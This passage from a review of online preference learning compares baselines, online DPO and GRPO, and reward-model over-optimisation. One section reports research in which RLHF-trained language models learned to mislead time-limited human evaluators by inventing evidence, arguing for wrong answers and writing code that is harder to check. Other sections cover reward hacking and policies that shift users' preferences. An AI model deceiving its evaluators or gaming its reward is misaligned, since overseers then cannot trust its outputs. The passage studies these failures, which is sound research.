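where $V^\mu$ is the old policy's average reward. The second term is a brake that gets stronger as $y$ becomes more likely. If the baseline equals the average reward, the brake disappears. The pushes then stay the same however far the policy has moved, and one response ends up with all the probability. The winner is the response with the largest $\mu(y)(r(y)-V)$, so a good and common response can beat a better but rarer one.

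Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt. A good one has a reward of 0.8, a better one has a reward of 1, and a bad one has a reward of 0. The average reward at the start is 0.68.

| | Good response | Better response | Bad response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.68 |
| After training, baseline 0.68 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| After training, baseline 0.58 | 74% | 26% | 0% | 0.85 |

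The best response disappears with the higher baseline, and later rounds cannot recover it because the policy no longer generates it. The lower baseline makes that response more common, and the next round can build on it.

In this example, the collapsed policy is still better than the one it started from. In a real language model, the same weights produce the responses to every prompt, so losing variety on some prompts can damage the rest. Arnal and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on high-school mathematics problems. A copy of the model wrote the responses, and they replaced that copy only every 250 steps. Accuracy collapsed in all seven runs with the baseline at the average reward, while training stayed stable in seven runs with the baseline 0.1 lower.

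Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to every signal, so it is an affirmative nudge. Without a nudge, the two signals for each pair, $p-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12-p$, sum to zero, so the algorithm of Asghari and colleagues trains at the critical point where the brake disappears. This is probably why such a small constant makes so much difference. However, Arnal and colleagues used responses that were much more out of date, and they based rewards on correct answers instead of preferences. Neither paper tests whether the same mechanism caused both collapses.

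Two papers support this account. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that collapse follows a period in which training repeatedly pushes down low-reward responses from an old version of the policy. Its method treats tokens that have become extremely unlikely in this way as a warning sign and blocks updates that would make the problem worse. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) proves that shifting the baseline by a constant acts as a form of *pessimism*, or caution about responses that the data hardly cover. With the shift, the paper's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the trained model should match, rather than every policy the model could represent.

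A bigger nudge isn't always better. Arnal and colleagues found that a very low baseline makes learning much slower. With a nudge above one half, Asghari and colleagues' update would reinforce every response it was applied to, including those certain to lose.

### Training without a reward model

The main alternative to this design is online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly from comparisons of its own responses. As in SAIL, the policy implies the reward, so there is no separate reward model to train and store. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) explains that DPO and the two-stage method have the same best policy if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. Any difference in practice comes from limited data, imperfect training, or preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

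DPO began as an offline method that used a fixed set of comparisons. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a detailed recipe for repeating it with new responses, partly because the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 had not released all their data and training details. Most later versions still collect comparisons in batches, so *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes them as only partially online.

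DPO handles old responses better than REINFORCE. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), plain REINFORCE got much worse at school mathematics as its training data became more out of date. DPO held up better, but did less well than the paper's own method. A likely reason DPO held up better is that it gives a pair less weight once the policy clearly favours the preferred response. REINFORCE weights a response by its reward, so the weight stays the same even after the policy has learned from it.

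The argument for a separate reward model is that it can score responses nobody has compared. In the algorithm of Asghari and colleagues, 64 choices between responses lead to policy updates on about 256 pairs, and the reward model alone judges three quarters of those pairs. If people label the data for online DPO, 64 choices give 64 pairs. Asghari and colleagues tried several methods without a reward model, and the best one did somewhat better than offline training but fell well short of their online algorithm. This is direct evidence on how much each method learns from the same number of choices. But it comes from a single team that used simulated choices and its own versions of the rival methods, and the paper gives few details about how those methods were set up.

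*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that online DPO did about as well as *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). GRPO has the policy write several responses to each prompt, scores them, and raises or lowers the probability of each according to how its score compares with the group's average. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary user requests and, in separate runs, on mathematics. GPT-4o judged the responses to AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two sets of open-ended requests, and a program checked the mathematics.

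| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new responses after every 10 updates | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, new responses after every update | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Using fresh responses made far more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Replacing the response-writing copy of the model every 10 updates worked almost as well as replacing it after every update, except on Arena-Hard with this judge. On the user requests, 10 updates covered about 300 prompts, a much shorter gap than the 25,600 choices between rounds in the periodic runs of Asghari and colleagues. A gap of 100 updates worked for mathematics but made training on user requests unstable.

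These results don't contradict those of Asghari and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. For the user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used an existing reward model to score the responses, then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Online DPO therefore had an unlimited supply of labels. The study shows that the form of the policy update matters little once such a reward model is available, but not how to learn people's preferences from few answers.

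Online DPO can also collapse. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw its training suddenly diverge, and they made this less common by changing an optimiser setting that limits the size of updates when gradients are tiny. In the mathematics runs, responses could become extremely short if the reference model stayed fixed. Regularly updating the reference model reduced this risk, much as the moving anchor does for the other algorithm.

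Only Nie and colleagues have compared the two updates on real users. They trained two models from the same starting point on the same data, one with online DPO and one with GRPO. The GRPO model increased regular use by 1.52% over the DPO model, and the team switched to it. They suggest that GRPO does better because it learns from all the responses to a prompt, while DPO uses only two. However, Lanchantin and colleagues had tested a version of DPO that paired every correct response with every incorrect one, and found no substantial improvement in mathematics. Nie and colleagues also say that other design choices can matter more than the update, and their own test of recent prompts supports this. In both studies, DPO and GRPO got their labels from a reward model.

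*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training may often give better results but argues that offline methods are still worth improving. Offline methods need no labeller during training, which matters when the labellers are people. Online DPO is also limited because it can only learn from responses that the current model produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. Better questions may reduce the number of labels it needs, and in *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use the language model itself to choose them.

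Online DPO is a reasonable and simpler choice for a company that already has a good reward model. If the company has to learn a new preference from a limited number of human answers, the evidence favours training a separate reward model alongside the policy, but it comes from a single experiment with a simulated teacher. A stronger test would train both methods on the same number of human answers and have other people judge the results.

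## When does the learned preference model mislead the policy?

A reward model can predict most of a person's answers and still mislead a policy trained on it. Training moves the policy towards the behaviour that the model scores highest. Some of that behaviour is good, but some scores highly only because the model is wrong about the person's preferences. *Over-optimisation* means continuing to raise the learned reward after the behaviour has stopped improving by the person's own standard.

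*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt. The starting policy, a language model, writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a score for an irrelevant feature. Suppose this feature is an apology, which only the third response contains, so the third scores 1 and the others score 0. The learned rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table shows what happens as the penalty $c$ for leaving the starting policy weakens.

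| Penalty $c$ | First response | Second | Third | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Training first replaces the second response with the better first one, then replaces both with the third, an apology, which is the worst. The learned reward rises throughout. The error would be hard to notice on the starting policy's own responses, because the third response hardly ever appears among them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, the policy kept producing them, and training collapsed.

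### The rise and fall, measured

Tracking a policy's true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always in favour of the one it scored higher. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

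They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and a program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the errors lower it. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to $n=60{,}000$.

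Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. Unexpectedly, a larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the learned reward would not explain why the score falls instead of levelling off. With such noise, choosing responses with a higher learned reward would still raise the true reward on average, but by less than predicted. If the true reward and the noise varied equally, half of the apparent gain would be real. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

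The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length did not eliminate the problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that learn from visual rewards, and treats the spread of a particular failure and the fall in the average true score as two stages of one process. The table above shows both stages. At $c=0.1$, the bad response is already more than four times as common as at the start, but average quality is still rising, so a designer who watches only the average would miss the spread of the bad response.

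### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and in their model the data say nothing about any others. The best a policy can do is to find the best of those $2M$. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ responses is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence caps the gain in a similar way, so that

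$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They also constructed a method whose gain grows at the same rate.

The limit on policy change should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes data, and a looser one lets the policy exploit errors in the preference model. For best-of-n, the policy change $K$ is about $\log n-1$, so the number of candidates $n$ can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

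In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For the smallest model with error-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score. Curves in $\log M$, $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively. Tests on the two larger models favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ when the labels were error-free. If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 labels raises it by only about 40%.

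This result suggests that collecting more of the same data may not fix the reward model. But the theorem assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards, so it doesn't apply to a loop that collects preferences on the responses of an improving policy. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted stored responses rather than training a policy.

Limiting how far the policy can change does not make the reward model any better either. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty worked like early stopping, which still requires finding out where to stop. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

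### Cautious rewards and better reward models

Another remedy is to distrust high scores that the data don't support. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a model can be accurate on average over the comparisons while the policy concentrates on the places where its error is large and positive. Conservative methods lower the reward where the estimate is less trustworthy. One version uses the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models:

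$$r(x,y)=\min_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Liang and colleagues did nearly the opposite to encourage exploration, adding a bonus that raised the reward where the models disagreed. Such a bonus makes sense if the person will soon judge the result, but if nobody will, it makes sense to be cautious.

If a second reward model had not learned to reward apologies, it would score the third response at 0.24. That would be the minimum of the two scores, and the policy would avoid the response. If both models had learned the same mistake from the same comparisons, the minimum would be 0.64 and nothing would change. The evidence fits this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed ensembles as a remedy, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes the improvements there as limited and uses the minimum for that reason. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues also concluded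 in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

It is also hard to predict which reward model will work well once a policy trains on it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict consistently beat models without reasoning on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained on them. This may be partly because errors differ in their effects on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that policy gradient training can stall for an arbitrarily long time near mediocre responses, so a reward model that underrates such responses can do better than an accurate one. Ordinary accuracy counts helpful and harmful errors equally, so the paper proposes accuracy measures that weight each error by the harm it does to training.

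### Whether fresh comparisons repair the error

An online loop can show the person the overrated behaviour and let them reject it. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should gain. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ with a new reward model, and the constants stay the same, the final score is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each additional round helps less. The extra rounds also don't change $\alpha$, so the loss from ordinary noise stays the same.

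*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* measured over-optimisation across four rounds of training, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter simulated teacher. In each round, the teacher compared the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation decreased each round, but for most designs the gains faded after the third, and every design still showed a little over-optimisation after the fourth. Fitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Starting each round from the original policy was safe but limited how much the policy could improve. Policies that carried on from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

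*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that further labelling will correct some of the reward model's errors. Under certain local conditions, a step that raises the learned reward also moves the policy towards responses that the reward model misjudges. The policy's worst responses are then the most useful ones to label next. This correction depends on the person recognising bad responses, which a gold model always does by definition.

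### When the person misses the fault

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared what people approved with what was correct. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The correct verdicts came from readers without a time limit in the first task and from a much larger set of tests in the second.

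The question-answering model was trained in separate runs on two reward models, one specific to the task and one fitted to general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
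| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually check for.

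In the programming experiment, there were too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and it agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the reward misses the same errors as the evaluators, as one would expect of a reward model fitted to their answers.

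Fresh comparisons from these evaluators would have made the problem worse by confirming the false answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Held-out judgments catch a policy that exploits only the reward model, but not one that exploits the person, unless the checkers have more time or better information than those who gave the training answers. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs from the model's internal activity. Their detector was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but no better than chance on their own model.

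People also tend to approve of flawed responses that are confident, long or flattering, as Wen and colleagues note from earlier studies. Suppose that users choose a flattering wrong answer over a plain correct one 60% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit then scores the flattering answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. Adding data from more users with the same bias would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

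A robot can also be rewarded for how its behavior looks. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Suppose the delivery customer's true weights are 1 for speed and 3 for smoothness, but they judge the routes from a video that hides four fifths of the difference in smoothness. They will answer as if their weights were 1 and 0.6.

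| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the customer | 1.60 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Value that the answers imply | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

With unlimited answers, the program learns the bottom row exactly and drives A, the worst of the three. The posterior over the weights would be extremely narrow by then, so neither an ensemble nor an uncertainty penalty would reveal the problem, although riding in the vehicle would.

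### Answers that depend on what people expect of the agent

A person's answer can also depend on how capable they think the agent is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will make small driving errors, the person should prefer the inland road, even when both clips being compared end safely.

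The regret rule assumes that people compare each action with the best possible behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues replace that with the behaviour of an agent the person imagines, $\pi_b$:

$$P(\zeta_1\succ\zeta_2)=\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\zeta_1}\gamma^tA^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\zeta_2}\gamma^tA^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)$$

The *advantage* $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the imagined agent's usual behaviour in state $s$, if this agent takes over afterwards. The ideal belief is the one that leads to the best trained policy. If the person's estimate of an action's value is off by $\delta$ from that ideal, the policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in value. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of one point can reduce its value by up to 100 points. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of single steps and a policy that follows all of them.

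The experiment measured the effect in a small grid world with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth -200. The agent takes a random action with a fixed probability. A simulated teacher answers based on its own assumption about that probability.

| Randomness the teacher assumes | True randomness 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
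| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The numbers are average returns. A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but when the true randomness was 0.1, assuming a perfect agent worked better. Underestimating a perfect agent reduced returns more here than overestimating a clumsy one.

An experiment tested whether real people answer this way. One group watched a video of a car driving well, another watched a video of it crashing, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with one clip in each pair showing a faster drive and the other a more careful one. The analysis covered 138 people and included only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash chose the careful drive more often than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was statistically significant but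 small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

The authors suggest telling people about the agent's limits or showing them the current policy before each round of questions, but they tested neither. Showing the current policy suits an online loop, although the ideal belief is about the policy *after* training, which nobody has seen yet.

### People who are still finding out what they like

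Someone who has never used a delivery robot may not know how much a jerky ride will bother them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. A learner repeatedly chooses actions and experiences rewards from a fixed function $R^*$ that they don't know at first. A program has to infer $R^*$ from the choices alone, and what it can infer depends on how the learner learns.

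The weaker assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that their average shortfall from the best action shrinks to zero. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total shortfall after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$. If the program guesses each time that the learner's most recent action is best, its own total shortfall is at most $1+f(T)$. But it can't learn how the other actions compare because, as with perfectly consistent comparisons, the choices don't show how strong the preference is.

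The stronger assumption is that the learner picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat R_t(a)}$, where $\hat R_t$ is their current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth. The program then counts how often the learner has chosen each action. If $p_t(a)$ is that share, its estimate is

$$R_t(a)=\frac1\beta\log p_t(a)+\text{constant}$$

For example, if $\beta=1$ and the customer has taken A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times, A is worth $\log 2=0.69$ more than B, and B is worth $\log 3=1.10$ more than C. Early experiments distort the counts, but their share of the counts shrinks over time. If the learner's total error grows as $\sqrt T$, the program's total error does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the average error shrinks towards zero. The bound applies only after the learner has tried every action, and it is weak for actions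 the learner rarely takes.

The theory covers observed choices rather than comparisons and requires a known $\beta$, but it suggests giving less weight to early answers in a preference loop. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that keeping every old comparison worked best, but its simulated teacher had a fixed standard. It is unclear which approach is better when the teacher is a person who is still learning.

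### When the policy changes the person

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume there is a true reward to discover, but a policy might change what the person wants. Suppose the delivery customer starts with a weight of 0.5 each on speed and smoothness. After months of fast rides, they get impatient and the weight on speed rises to 0.7. Months of smooth rides would instead lower it to 0.3, and Route B would leave it at 0.5.

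| Route the robot keeps driving | Later weight on speed | Value by the original standard | Value by the later standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

B is best by the customer's original preferences, but A and C both look better than B by the preferences the customer ends up with, because each has led the customer to like it. Answers collected at the end would be honest and the fitted weights would be correct, so more data can't settle which preferences should count. People also come to like things for good reasons, so it isn't obvious that the original preferences should always be protected.

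Whether training encourages such changes depends on what the return includes. If the reward model scores each trip separately, the robot gets no credit for making the customer impatient. The preference can still drift from round to round, as each new set of answers favours what the robot has been doing. If the return includes the customer's approval over the following months, changing the customer is one way to raise it. The same can happen over a long conversation with a language model, because earlier replies can affect how the user judges later ones. Raising the return by changing a person's taste is steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense.

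A company could keep some answers from before the robot arrived and check the finished policy against them, or compare customers whose robots had different policies. Either method would reveal a change in preferences, but not whether the change was good. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Dandekar and colleagues come closest to measuring such influence, but they tested people's judgment of facts and of a car's ability within a single session. Neither followed people long enough to see whether their preferences changed.

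### Simulated teachers and real people

Experiments in which a program answers the queries contain none of these human errors unless someone builds them in. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their method on anyone but the authors, and only 41% of those had included non-experts. Simulated teachers remain popular because they come with a known reward for measuring the final policy and, as Lee and colleagues note in *B-Pref*, make experiments faster.

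Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues made the most careful comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, with 1,000 labelled pairs per task. The labels came from the official reward in one version and from a majority vote of 50 people per pair in the other. The table gives the robot's score as a share of the score achieved by training on the official reward.

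| Task | Up to the last questions: people | Up to the last questions: program | Afterwards: people | Afterwards: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

In a separate test on the first round alone, people and the program labelled the same clips, and the people's labels led to better policies on all three tasks. The authors think this is because people could call two clumsy movements equally good, whereas the program never did. The program's advantage came at the end, when the robot was already close to the goal and its remaining faults were hard to see.

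A majority vote of 50 people removes most individual mistakes, so the late gap must come largely from something those people had in common. Part of it may come from a different idea of the task. People had seen only a description of walking, not the official formula, and the robot that learned to "walk" from their answers was running, with both feet off the ground. Using only the pairs on which people agreed most did not reliably help. The score fell from 0.66 to 0.55 for standing and from 0.87 to 0.56 for walking, and rose slightly for running.

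Results on other tasks vary. *MENTOR* (2024) found that people and a program disagreed on 10% to 20% of labels but that robots learned from both at a similar speed. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which added demonstrations to the comparisons, human answers worked about as well as simulated ones in most games and better in one, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. One cause was that people tried to help by favouring behaviour they thought would lead to success later, and the reward model learned to assign reward to that behaviour itself. The same habit had been an advantage in the racing game that Christiano and colleagues tested.

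Simulated teachers can guide the choice between methods if they rank the methods as human teachers would. Muslimani and Taylor cite Metcalf and colleagues as evidence of discrepancies between algorithms, but that study trained only one algorithm. Muslimani and Taylor's own method trains the reward model to give random behaviour the lowest reward before the teacher answers any questions. With simulated teachers, it significantly improved performance in 23 of 36 combinations of task and algorithm and never significantly reduced it. With 16 people answering 40 or 48 queries per run, it still beat PEBBLE on both tasks tested. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which uses ratings instead of comparisons, also found that its method kept its lead with human ratings and did only slightly worse than with simulated ones.

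*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) comes closest to showing a changed ranking. Its method had the best average with both human and simulated teachers, and one rival scored about the same with both. Another rival, PT+CQL, did far worse with the simulated teacher than with people, so a simulated test alone would have underrated it. The three studies are weak evidence that simulated rankings can be trusted in general, because the method that stayed ahead in each was the researchers' own, and none of the studies was designed to find a case where the ranking reverses.
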